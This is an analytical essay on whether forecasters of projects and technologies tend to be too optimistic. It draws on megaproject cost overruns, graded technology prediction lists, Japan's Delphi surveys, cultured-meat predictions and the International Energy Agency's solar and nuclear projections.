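Hirschman's best-known example was the Karnaphuli paper mill, in what is now Bangladesh. About 85% of the bamboo forest meant to supply its pulp died, and the managers found other raw materials. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) recounts his view that planners would probably never have approved the mill if they had foreseen the loss.

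Hirschman believed that planners omit both a decelerating factor and an accelerating one, and that the accelerating factor typically at least offsets the other. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested this on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries. They divided each project's final construction cost by its estimated cost, and its first-year use (the traffic on a road, or the power from a dam) by its estimated use. If Hirschman was right, use should typically have exceeded its forecast by more than cost did.

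On average, final costs were 1.39 times the estimate and first-year use was 0.9 times the forecast. Only 327 projects had figures for both, and their averages were 1.53 and 0.89. In 22% of these projects, use exceeded its forecast by more than cost exceeded its estimate. A light-rail line in Germany, for example, cost 78% more than planned, but its benefits exceeded their forecast by 158%.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein attribute the other 78% to a "malevolent hiding hand", but that label is too broad. It covers even a bridge that cost exactly what its planners expected and carried 1% fewer cars than they forecast. The averages are stronger evidence than the 78% figure.

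Hirschman's defenders replied in *World Development*, mostly to a companion paper Flyvbjerg had published there. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, blamed the method rather than the idea. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objected that the test left out costs and benefits over a project's whole life, its unintended effects, and the problem-solving that Hirschman cared about. He analysed 161 World Bank-funded projects and found the hiding hand more common than the planning fallacy.

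Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, answered that Ika had asked project supervisors to rate, from memory, projects they knew. Ika also counted ratings of 1 to 3 on a seven-point scale as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so even random answers would have produced more successes than failures. Flyvbjerg cited a review of transport projects which found that wider benefits typically add 10–20% where they exist. Even a 20% increase would raise the benefit ratio only from 0.89 to 1.07, well below the cost ratio of 1.53. He conceded that the hiding hand is real and occurs in about a fifth of projects.

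The later test by Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins favours Hirschman. They compared the net present value (benefits minus costs, in today's money) of 43 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank before and after construction. The benevolent pattern appeared in 33% of the projects and the malevolent one in 21%, while nearly half fit neither. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had classed 82% of their dams as malevolent. The results probably differ mainly because Flyvbjerg and Sunstein judged dams by their first year, while Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins counted everything the dams produced.

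The benefits side of this dispute hardly matters for forecasting dates, though. Heavy traffic can make up for a bridge's cost overrun, but it can't make the bridge open sooner. The cost figures are more useful here because, as Flyvbjerg points out, they already include the effects of problem-solving. A team that finds a cheaper method has a smaller overrun. The average overrun of 39% is what remained after people had solved the problems they could, so in large construction projects the overlooked difficulties were, on average, bigger than the overlooked solutions.

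Planners don't seem to have learned much from this record. Across 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found no significant trend in cost overruns.

### From one project to a whole field

The pruning result probably applies to forecasts of a whole technology, because it concerns how people read lists, and a forecaster's list of obstacles is much like a tree of reasons a car won't start. The planning fallacy applies less well. In a fifth experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other students would finish, and the observers' dates were too late. A company predicting when its own reactor will open is like the thesis writer, but an outsider predicting when anyone will build such a reactor is closer to the observer and may well predict too late a date.

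Each project record also follows only one team, while a technology arrives when the first team succeeds, however late the others are. Suppose ten teams each plan to reach a milestone by the same date, and each has a 7% chance of being on time, which is the on-time rate for nuclear plants in the Muskrat Falls report. If their delays are independent, the chance that at least one is on time is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%.

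As with alternative routes, a shared shortage could make all ten late together. But when one team finds a cheaper method, others may copy it, whereas a flooded foundation delays only the team that dug it. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein describe something like this in American regulation, where companies sometimes find unexpectedly cheap ways to comply. The studies they cite, all small, found errors in both directions and no systematic bias in the official estimates of costs and benefits. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein credit competent analysts and insulation from politics, so the companies' inventiveness may be only part of the reason.

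Solar projects have an average cost overrun of only 1% in Flyvbjerg's figures, yet the International Energy Agency's projections of solar growth were far too low for years. A project's cost is easier to forecast because the builder can get a price for the panels before work starts. The agency had to predict what thousands of manufacturers, installers and governments would do over the next two decades, which records of finished solar farms don't show.

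## Graded lists of technology predictions

Project records cover single teams, so to learn how well people predict whole technologies, researchers have gone back to old lists of dated predictions and checked which came true. Most report the share of predictions that were right, which alone doesn't show whether forecasters expected technology too soon or too late.

If a forecaster predicts that a machine will exist by 2000 and it arrives in 2010, or never, the forecaster was too optimistic. If it arrives in 1975, the grader marks the prediction correct, even if the forecaster expected it in 1999. Because this kind of grading never counts an early arrival as an error, nearly every prediction marked wrong was too optimistic.

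How to judge a score also depends on what the forecasters meant. A score of 50% would be perfect if they gave median dates but poor if they called the predictions very likely.

### Predictions with a deadline

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Specialists in a field did no better than anyone else. The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* breaks his results down into 18 areas in its section *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. The share of predictions that came true ranged from 18% in housing to 78% in new materials, with a median of 45%.

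Wise doesn't separate early arrivals from late ones, but he found that predictions of no change did no better and no worse than predictions of change. A failed prediction of change usually means that the forecaster overlooked an obstacle, while a failed prediction of no change means that they overlooked something that drove change. If the forecasters had been consistently too optimistic about the pace, their predictions of change should have failed more often. The similar success rates are only weak evidence against a one-sided bias, since Wise may have had too few predictions of no change to detect a difference.

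The best-known list dates from 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, named 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each one on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). A prediction passed if its average grade was "Okay" or better, and about 45% passed. The pass rate was about 80% in computing and communication and no higher than 50% in any other field.

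The 45% figure combines predictions graded "Not Yet", which were merely too early, with those that were wrong. The grades also don't record why a prediction failed. Two of the four lowest-rated predictions concerned human hibernation, where the obstacle was presumably technical. A third was the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. American engineers tested that in the 1960s, so Kahn and Wiener probably overlooked that hardly anyone would want it.

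In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) accepted Albright's grades and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also listed 25 less likely innovations and gave each one even odds, give or take a factor of five, which is a probability between about 17% and 83%. This implies that they gave each of the 100 innovations on the main list a probability above 83%. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident, but warned that many predictions were ambiguous and that nobody polled other experts in 1967 for comparison. Kahn and Wiener also said they were not trying to predict the future.

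Every item on the main list predicts that something will happen, so overconfidence and optimism about the pace produce the same errors here. Kahn and Wiener also listed ten radical possibilities that they didn't expect by 2000, if ever. A grader could have found some of those forecasts too pessimistic, but Albright's judges graded only the 100 items on the main list.

Albright attributes the good score in computing to trends that forecasters could follow, since costs were already falling and capabilities already rising steadily in 1967. The economist John Kay, looking at the futurology of the 1960s, called electronics an extraordinary sector that has misled people into exaggerating how fast everything else changes. If he is right, some of the optimism on such lists comes from applying the pace of one field to others, which is a different mistake from leaving out an obstacle.

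### Japan's regraded surveys

The largest body of evidence comes from Japan, where the government has asked experts about every five years since 1971 when hundreds of specific advances will happen over the next thirty years. It uses a two-round Delphi survey and publishes the median answer as the predicted date. Panels of experts later judge whether each advance has been fully realised, partly realised or not realised. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reported that about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had come true at least in part. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) also found a rate of about 70% for 1,596 topics, most of them from the surveys of the late 1990s and 2001.

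That 70% doesn't account for the dates. Yokoo didn't compare predicted years with actual ones, because the actual year is often hard to determine. But Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which ran the surveys, sorted the predictions in its first two by forecast date when it graded them in 1996. The table draws on NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997).

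| Forecast date | 1971 survey, fully realised | 1971 survey, at least partly | 1976 survey, fully realised | 1976 survey, at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1985 | 38% | 77% | 40% | 87% |
| 1986–1990 | 20% | 59% | 28% | 71% |
| 1991–1995 | 9% | 35% | 16% | 54% |
| 1996–2000 | 9% | 26% | 7% | 30% |
| After 2000 | 3% | 22% | 2% | 18% |

The 1991–1995 row gives the cleanest test, because the panels graded those topics at most five years after their forecast dates. If the experts' dates were unbiased, a little over half of the topics should have been realised by then. On the strict count, 9% had been in the first survey and 16% in the second. On the lenient count, the dates were too early in the first survey and about right in the second. However, that count is very lenient, because the panels could call a topic partly realised if its wording was vague enough to be open to interpretation.

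The experts' own revisions also suggest that earlier forecasts were too optimistic. The sixth survey repeated 382 topics from the fifth, five years earlier. Experts delayed their forecasts for 342 of them by at least three years and brought only two forward by that much, and the average forecast date moved 6.3 years later. Some delay is normal, because topics achieved between the surveys had presumably been dropped, leaving the slower ones. But the average delay exceeded the five years between surveys, so the experts thought these advances were, on average, further away than before. They also rated the same topics as less important, so a gloomier mood may explain part of the change. Preventing cancer from spreading is a typical case. The 1970s survey expected a practical method by 1993, and the survey of 2009–2010 expected general clinical use by 2032.

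The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) shows that the questions changed between the first survey and the fifth. Short-range topics fell from 24% of the survey to under 2%, and later surveys asked more often whether a technology would come into wide use, which depends on society as well as engineering. The share of topics fully realised after twenty years also fell, from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth, but because the questions changed, this does not show that the experts grew steadily more optimistic.

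Biology, by contrast, often progressed faster than forecast. The fifth survey had 46 life-science topics with forecast dates after 2010, and the panels judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. Yokoo lists 13 topics from that survey that were at least partly realised more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine. However, none of the 13 was fully realised, and they include topics such as explaining the neurobiology of human emotion, where a panel could find partial success at almost any time. Cloning is a firmer example. Experts in the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from body cells by 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the survey's use of the median, which hides the few respondents who see a breakthrough coming.

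These panels also recorded why predictions failed, which few graders do. Technical difficulty was by far the most common reason in the first two surveys, followed by cost, social problems, lack of demand, and the arrival of a rival technology. Cost matters most in transport, energy and construction, and rival technologies matter most in communications and electronics. Several predictions failed because of changes outside the laboratory. For example, Japan ran its second survey soon after the oil crisis, when experts expected substitutes such as liquefied coal to become practical. Oil prices then stabilized, and the substitutes were too expensive.

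Japan is the only country that has repeated such a survey without a break for decades. Only repeated surveys show experts changing their predicted dates, so Japan's has an advantage over the British programme that Brandes (2009) assessed in *The UK technology foresight programme*.

### Counting early arrivals as errors

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast had to come true between year seven and year thirteen, so the rule can catch predictions that were too early or too late. The article grew out of a project by the Tauri Group, a consultancy, for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and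 What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the group's analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents for its 2012 report and could check 1,055 of them against later evidence.

About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years out succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts. The real drop in accuracy is larger, because the 30% rule allows longer-range forecasts a larger timing error. Expert forecasts identified the most events that did happen, while quantitative methods predicted the timing best. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take as to underestimate it.

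The even split between early and late arrivals that Fye and colleagues found is the strongest evidence in any of these studies against a one-sided bias, but a forecast's timing error can be measured only if the event has happened. Suppose forecasters name 2010 for a hundred events, and a grader checks in 2012. The sample will include events that arrived in 2005 but not those that will arrive in 2020. If early and late arrivals balance among the events that have already happened, late ones will outnumber early ones once the rest happen. Unless Fye and colleagues counted overdue events as late, their result is compatible with a good deal of optimism.

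The TechCast project forecasts the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. According to the National Academies, it relies on volunteer experts. Its founder, William Halal, reported in 2013 that the average error at a ten-year horizon was +3/−1 years. That figure comes from the summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which doesn't explain the signs. If plus means that the technology came late, the experts erred somewhat more towards optimism than pessimism. Experts also apparently judged whether each technology had reached 30%, so the grades depend partly on opinion.

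Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions about warfare in 2020 for the US Army, drawing on five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the predictions, with at least four grading each one. A prediction counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, the system had passed its qualifying tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Predictions could also receive partial credit. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and armour.

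Much of the gap between Kott and Perconti's 0.76 and Fye's 14% comes from different grading rules. If a weapon predicted in 1995 for 2020 appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti's graders would count a success, but the prediction would fail under Fye's rule because the window didn't open until 2012. If the weapon appeared in 2024, the prediction would fail under Kott and Perconti's rule and succeed under Fye's. Kott and Perconti also dropped the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research goes well" into "will be available", which should have lowered the score. They accepted experimental use as well, which should have raised it.

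They also don't report when each technology arrived, so for most of the predictions the only error they can show is that a technology missed its deadline. A few of their 81 predictions were negative and could be wrong in the opposite direction. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, for example, predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two other sources predicted an aircraft laser able to destroy other aircraft. They also summarise a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente that had a more even design. It graded 18 predictions about mental health care from 1981, nine that something would happen and nine that it wouldn't. After thirty years, 13 were right. It would be useful to know how many of the other five were things that unexpectedly happened and how many were things that unexpectedly didn't, but five cases couldn't settle much.

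### Eighty misses in one direction

In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan gathered and graded 273 public predictions about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. Most came from companies and a handful of researchers. By January 2022, 90 predictions about cultured meat reaching the market had come due. Ten were right, and the other 80 had all expected more cultured meat on sale than there was.

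Even the ten correct predictions make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Three of the first nine were statements such as that cultured meat was "at least two years" away, which came true partly because the product was late. Another was a company's announcement of a sale that same week. Nobody correctly predicted sales more than seven years ahead. The first product, a chicken nugget made of about 70% cultured meat, went on sale in a Singapore restaurant in December 2020, and its maker sold it at a loss.

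Dullaghan didn't record a cause for each failed prediction, but readers of his post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed several. A former cultured-meat scientist thought the core technical problems were much harder than most people know "or would care to admit". Others pointed to the need to attract money and to wishful thinking, since many people in the field regard factory farming as a moral catastrophe. One blamed the pandemic for some of the delay, but that can't explain why one company missed its own deadline of the end of 2019 for nuggets in Asia.

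As with nuclear budgets, the misses don't show how much the forecasters overlooked and how much they knew but didn't disclose. The misses are also far from 80 independent tests, because they all concern one product.

After the promoters' forecasts, a more sceptical panel commissioned by Rethink Priorities, the research organisation where Dullaghan worked, gave cultured meat a low chance of reaching significant production volumes. The Unjournal's *Rethinking the Future of Cultured Meat* revisited that forecast after newer and more hopeful reports from the industry. In the comments on *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production*, The Unjournal reported that its evaluators found some of Dullaghan and Linch Zhang's choices in the study too pessimistic. So forecasts for the same product may err in different directions depending on who makes them.

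### How much the grader matters

Admirers of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as essentially correct. The programmer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list behind that claim and arrived at 7%. Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking the forecasters himself, and the others did about as badly. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Some, including Alvin Toffler, had written mostly predictions too vague to score.

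Forecasters who grade themselves report higher scores. The futurist Andy Hines, on his blog Andy Hinesight, puts his own and his colleagues' forecasts at about 67%. One forecaster's scores differ more between graders, at 86% and 7%, than scores differ between fields or methods in the other studies, so comparing percentages across graders is nearly useless. The first Japanese survey scores 26% or 64% depending on whether partial success counts. Vague wording usually helps the forecaster, because a lenient grader can accept something weaker than the prediction and so count a late technology as on time.

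Luu grades predictions as right or wrong, not as early or late, but his explanation of Kurzweil's errors concerns pace. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that the gain would exceed a year per year within ten years. Luu puts the actual gain at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil's error here came from starting with too high a rate and assuming it would rise, not from omitting a factor. Luu says Toffler tended to call a trend important and lasting just when it was about to stop, which is much closer to omitting a factor that slows a trend.

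Luu did find better forecasters, such as the engineer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%. They knew their subjects deeply and learned from old mistakes. But Luu admits he chose them from memory, and people remember the predictions that came true. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bad predictions, which can produce a perfect record without teaching the forecaster anything about when technologies arrive.

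### Amara's law

The futurist Roy Amara is credited with the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, applied it to cultured meat in a comment that a reader copied under Dullaghan's post. He thought the predictions had the rate wrong but perhaps not the eventual outcome. He suggested that this pattern arises because people have trouble imagining exponential growth, hype comes in cycles, and society takes a long time to absorb a new technology.

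If Amara's law held for arrival dates, near dates would prove too early and distant dates too late. The first half fits well enough, since cultured-meat companies usually gave dates only a few years ahead and were nearly always late. The second half fits badly. In the Japanese surveys, the topics that experts placed furthest away came true least often, though this is partly because they had less time to come true before the panels graded them. A fairer comparison uses topics from the two surveys with dates in 1991–1995, which were 20 to 24 years away for the first group of experts and 15 to 19 for the second, and which the panels graded in the same year. Of the longer forecasts, 35% had come true at least in part, against 54% of the shorter ones. The same pattern holds for dates in 1986–1990. The longer forecasts were therefore more over-optimistic than the shorter ones, whereas under Amara's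 law they would have been too pessimistic.

Life science and network services fit the law better. Fye and colleagues found that long-term forecasts fail more often, but their published summary doesn't break down the direction of errors by forecast horizon.

Amara's law is about the effects of technology rather than dates, and none of these studies measured the size of those effects. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of Kahn and Wiener's best-rated predictions, but its grade doesn't show whether they foresaw how large the effects of computers would be. Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, but did not determine whether they were too large or too small. The long-run half of the law is therefore mostly untested, except as a claim about dates, and the Japanese figures count against that claim.

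### Inventions that nobody listed

A list contains only the inventions that forecasters expected, which limits the errors a grader can find. If forecasters overlook an obstacle, a listed invention fails to appear on time, and the grader records an error. If they overlook a breakthrough, most of the possible outcomes do not show up in the grades.

An unforeseen breakthrough may bring a listed invention forward, which deadline grading counts as a success. It may create something that isn't on the list, which is never graded. Or it may make a listed invention pointless, which the grader records as a failure. Japan's fifth survey expected an international ISDN network (a digital version of the telephone system) to cover almost every country by 2004, and the panel marked this unrealised because of a rival technology. The forecast failed because progress was faster in another technology, although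 the miss looks like optimism about progress. Experts had foreseen many of the services that the internet now provides, and Yokoo notes that each of the first five surveys included some of them, without the word "internet".

Promoters skew the lists as well, because companies need investors and a date thirty years off attracts few. Sandberg also suspected a publication bias, in which pessimists make no predictions because they think the technology is impossible or irrelevant, or their own dates are too uncertain to state. The Japanese surveys suffer less from this because the organisers asked a panel about every topic. But the organisers still chose topics that somebody considered promising, and people are most likely to have underestimated the difficulties of those topics.

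How much this matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to know when a particular, already famous technology will arrive is in much the same position as the people who wrote the lists, and should expect to share their optimism. But the lists cannot show whether technology as a whole advances faster than expected, because they leave out the technologies nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of the whole literature and consider failing to forecast a technology just as serious an error as forecasting one that never came. None of these graders tried the reverse audit, which would start from the technologies that mattered in 2000 and look for each of them in the lists of 1967.

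## Audits of energy projections

Every year, energy agencies have to estimate how much of each fuel the world will use decades ahead, not just the ones they find promising, so their projections can turn out too high or too low. Critics have repeatedly reviewed the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, mainly because of its figures for solar power.

### Solar power, edition by edition

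Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the best-known comparison. He charted the International Energy Agency's successive projections of yearly solar additions against the actual additions, using editions from 13 of the previous 16 years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017). In every edition since 2002, the agency had expected the solar market to shrink or barely grow.

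The older figures in the table come from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?*, published by Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, and from DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). Most of the others come from the trade publication pv magazine: *EuPD Research* (2011), *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* and, for 2025, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach their rated output only in strong sunshine.

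| Edition | Agency's projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW |
| 2010 | 85 GW in place by the end of 2017 | 402 GW |
| 2011 | 740 terawatt-hours generated in 2035 | about 2,800 in 2025 |
| 2015 | Yearly additions stay below the 2013 level | 99 GW added in 2017 |
| 2018 | 90 GW added in 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Yearly additions peak at 657 GW in 2040 | 605 GW in 2025 |

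The 2011 projection implied that solar generation would grow by 15% a year from 2009. Solar generation grew by about 36% a year, and by 2025 it was nearly four times the level the agency had projected for 2035.

The last row comes from a scenario in which the agency works backwards from net-zero emissions by 2050. In *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025), Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland checked it and all the other projections in the *Outlooks* of 1993 to 2022. In a summary for pv magazine, they write that the agency got total energy demand largely right but greatly underestimated renewable electricity, and solar most of all.

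Some of the gap comes from differences in how solar capacity is measured. Panels produce direct current (DC), and the grid takes alternating current (AC). A solar farm's DC capacity is often larger than its AC capacity because it has more panels than its grid connection can carry at full sun. Energy modellers use AC figures, while many market reports use DC. China reported 277 GW of new solar in AC terms for 2024, which Jäger-Waldau (2025), in *Snapshot of photovoltaics*, converts to about 354 GW in DC terms, 28% more. A difference of that size matters for recent years, but it is too small to explain a tenfold error.

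Small errors in the growth rate could explain the underestimates of solar capacity. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the agency projected growth of 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010, while actual growth averaged 38%. Over a decade, capacity increases 5.7-fold at 19% a year and 25-fold at 38%. Each new edition started from the latest actual figure, but the agency didn't correct the growth rate enough.

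As with cultured meat, the agency's misses are closer to one mistake repeated for two decades than to twenty independent tests. Other forecasters made it too. Greenpeace, which supports solar power, expected growth to slow to 24–32% a year in its scenarios of 2007–2010, and Creutzig found that these were also too low. That makes it harder to blame the whole error on the agency's politics, as some critics do. Claudia Kemfert of the German Institute for Economic Research told DW that the agency had probably left out the rising cost of nuclear power and the external costs of fossil fuels for political and economic reasons.

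### What the projections left out

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey compared the agency's scenarios and came to suspect that it treated policy as the main or only driver. In the 2017 edition, projected yearly solar installations in 2040 were almost twice as high if governments renewed policies that would otherwise expire, and roughly doubled again if they adopted much stronger climate policies.

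A projection that treats policy as the only driver of solar deployment omits the effect of falling costs on demand. The world had roughly 500 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would multiply that by five, which is 2.3 doublings. Panel costs have fallen by 20–25% with each doubling, so panels would end up 40–49% cheaper, yet the agency's projection included almost no increase in purchases in response.

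Koomey also found a contradiction in the policy explanation. If policy had caused all the past growth, keeping the same policies should have kept solar growing as before, but each of the agency's projections showed growth stopping almost immediately.

Creutzig adds factors that energy models in general handled badly. Modellers often represented climate policy as a single carbon price across the whole economy, whereas Germany guaranteed solar producers a fixed price for their power and California required utilities to buy renewable electricity. Modellers also assumed that society always picks the cheapest option, but many households were willing to pay extra for panels on their own roofs. They also underestimated the costs of competing technologies.

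These factors reinforced one another. Subsidies and enthusiasts paid for the early panels, production made panels cheaper, and lower prices attracted buyers who needed no subsidy. A modeller who included both policy and cost but did not model their effects on each other would still have missed most of the growth.

The agency had also been too pessimistic about financing. A solar farm has no fuel to buy, so its owner pays nearly the whole cost at the start, usually with borrowed money, and the interest rate strongly affects the price of the power. In 2020 the agency revised its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects, and this alone raised its projections significantly, according to *‘Exceptional new normal’* (Evans, 2021).

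Koomey also suspected that the agency's model capped variable power, but the evidence for this is the weakest. He and colleagues had found such caps at three levels in the American government's model, where they limited wind power even with a high carbon tax. He was only guessing about the agency's model, which outsiders couldn't inspect.

Creutzig and colleagues came close to a rerun that could show whether the omitted factors caused the error. They put solar's actual growth and costs, along with a revised learning rate, into REMIND, a model of the world's energy system, economy and climate. Solar then supplied 30–50% of electricity in 2050 without subsidy, compared with about 5–17% in earlier scenarios that fed into the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The exact share depended on the floor cost, the level below which experience no longer reduces the cost of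 panels.

The factors the study changed clearly matter a great deal, but it changed several at once, so the result doesn't separate the effect of learning from the effect of starting with up-to-date figures. The study also ran the model forward to 2050. Explaining the old errors would have required starting the model in 2000 and checking whether it reproduced the growth that followed.

### Scenarios and forecasts

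The agency says that its critics misunderstand the *Outlook*, which contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions". Its main scenario estimates how much solar power the world would build if governments did only what they had already announced. A low estimate may therefore be correct under that assumption, and the gap between it and what was built may come from policies that governments adopted later.

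Nobody can test this directly, because governments did change their policies. Several indirect tests are possible, and the reply does badly on most of them.

One test is to compare actual solar growth with scenarios that assume stronger policies. The agency also publishes normative scenarios, which start from a climate goal and describe what would achieve it. If unannounced policies were the only thing missing from the main scenario, actual growth should have fallen between it and the normative ones. Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, examined data collected by Lopez and colleagues and found that solar additions had far exceeded the normative scenarios too. This happened even though governments had not adopted policies as strong as those scenarios assumed.

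The agency's reply doesn't apply to its explicit market forecasts, which were also too low, according to PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?*. In May 2021, the agency raised its forecast of wind and solar growth by more than 25% from six months earlier, and its forecast for 2021 was nearly 40% higher than the one it had made in May 2020. One reason Evans lists is that more Chinese projects were going ahead without subsidies than the agency had expected, which is an effect of falling costs. Another is the expected extension of American tax credits, a policy change that fits the agency's reply. The May 2020 forecast had also allowed for heavy disruption from the pandemic, but most of it ended after one quarter, so the agency had overestimated a decelerating factor.

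The size of the gap is also a problem for the agency's explanation. Unearthed argues that solar power's ability to deliver increased tenfold between 2005 and 2010, but governments' ambitions for it did not. Hoekstra made a similar point in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), arguing that the explanation would require governments to add large unplanned subsidies every year, which they hadn't always done.

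Later policies probably account for some of the error in the IEA's projections, but not most of it. The agency has moved closer to its critics' view. In 2024 it wrote that policies are "not the only forces" behind the growth of clean energy and pointed to strong cost drivers (IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* (2024)).

The label also matters less than the agency suggests, because people use the scenarios as forecasts. According to Creutzig, modellers often use them to calibrate the scenarios that inform the IPCC. A factor missing from one model can therefore be missing from many others, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

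### The slowdown of 2026

The world is on course to install less solar capacity in 2026 than in 2025, which would be the first annual fall in over a decade. The agency expects 547 GW in 2026, after 634 GW in 2025, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026). BloombergNEF, a research company, expects 556 GW for 2026. The agency had first counted 605 GW for 2025, while the trade body SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW.

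China is the main cause of the slowdown. Kizhakedath (2026), in *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*, reports that the country replaced fixed payments for new solar and wind power with competitive auctions in June 2025, and that its solar additions fell by almost 55% in the first nine months of 2026. Growth in global solar additions was already slowing before that. SolarPower Europe's figures, in PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity*, show yearly additions rising by 85%, then 32%, then 12%.

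This time some of the forecasts were too high. TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026* reported that, at the end of 2025, BloombergNEF had forecast 649 GW of solar installations for 2026, a fall of 0.9%. BloombergNEF gave the same figure in August 2026, then cut it by 93 GW at the end of November. China accounted for about 73% of the cut, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). The forecasters had already given the Chinese reform as a reason for the small decline, but they underestimated its effect.

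Policy can slow solar power as well as speed it up. In October 2025, the IEA lowered its forecast for renewable growth in the United States by almost 50%, mainly because the government was ending tax credits early (IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*). A scenario that holds policy constant will therefore be too high when governments withdraw support, just as it was too low in the years when they were mostly adding it.

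Grid limits have also started to matter. Panels in the same region all produce the most around midday, so as more are installed, midday power prices fall and grid operators have to switch some plants off. Joule Post describes a midday glut that has spread from Asia to Brazil and much of Europe. Koomey was right that such limits weren't holding solar back in 2018, since yearly additions grew about sixfold afterward. But the agency's model would have been wrong about when the limits applied and perhaps right that they existed.

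### Nuclear power, carbon capture and hydrogen

The agency's 2010 edition underestimated solar power and overestimated nuclear power. It projected 470 GW of nuclear capacity by the end of 2017, but the actual figure was 353 GW, according to DW. That figure excludes reactors that were shut down for long periods, many of them in Japan. With those included, the total was about 390 GW, and the projection was still a fifth too high.

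The agency published that edition four months before the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011. Japan then shut down all its reactors for a time, and Germany decided to close its own. Such an accident is a good example of an omitted decelerating factor, since forecasters knew that one could happen but not when. The agency's normative scenarios were also too high on nuclear power, and Pielke finds that actual generation has been below all of them since 2010. He thinks the agency may have been "not wrong, just too early", given signs of a nuclear revival.

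Older nuclear projections missed by much more. In the early 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency projected several thousand gigawatts by 2000, roughly ten times the actual capacity of about 350 GW. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, so many of the planned plants were no longer needed. High interest rates, cost overruns and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also slowed nuclear construction.

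Carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and buries it, fell even further behind. The International Energy Agency's 2009 roadmap called for 100 large projects by 2020, storing about 300 million tonnes a year. The projects operating in 2020 could capture about 40 million. Few governments charged enough for emissions to make capture profitable, and several withdrew money they had promised. The technology also had problems. At Kemper in Mississippi, a power company spent about $7.5 billion on a coal plant meant to capture its emissions, then gave up on the coal technology in 2017 and burned natural gas.

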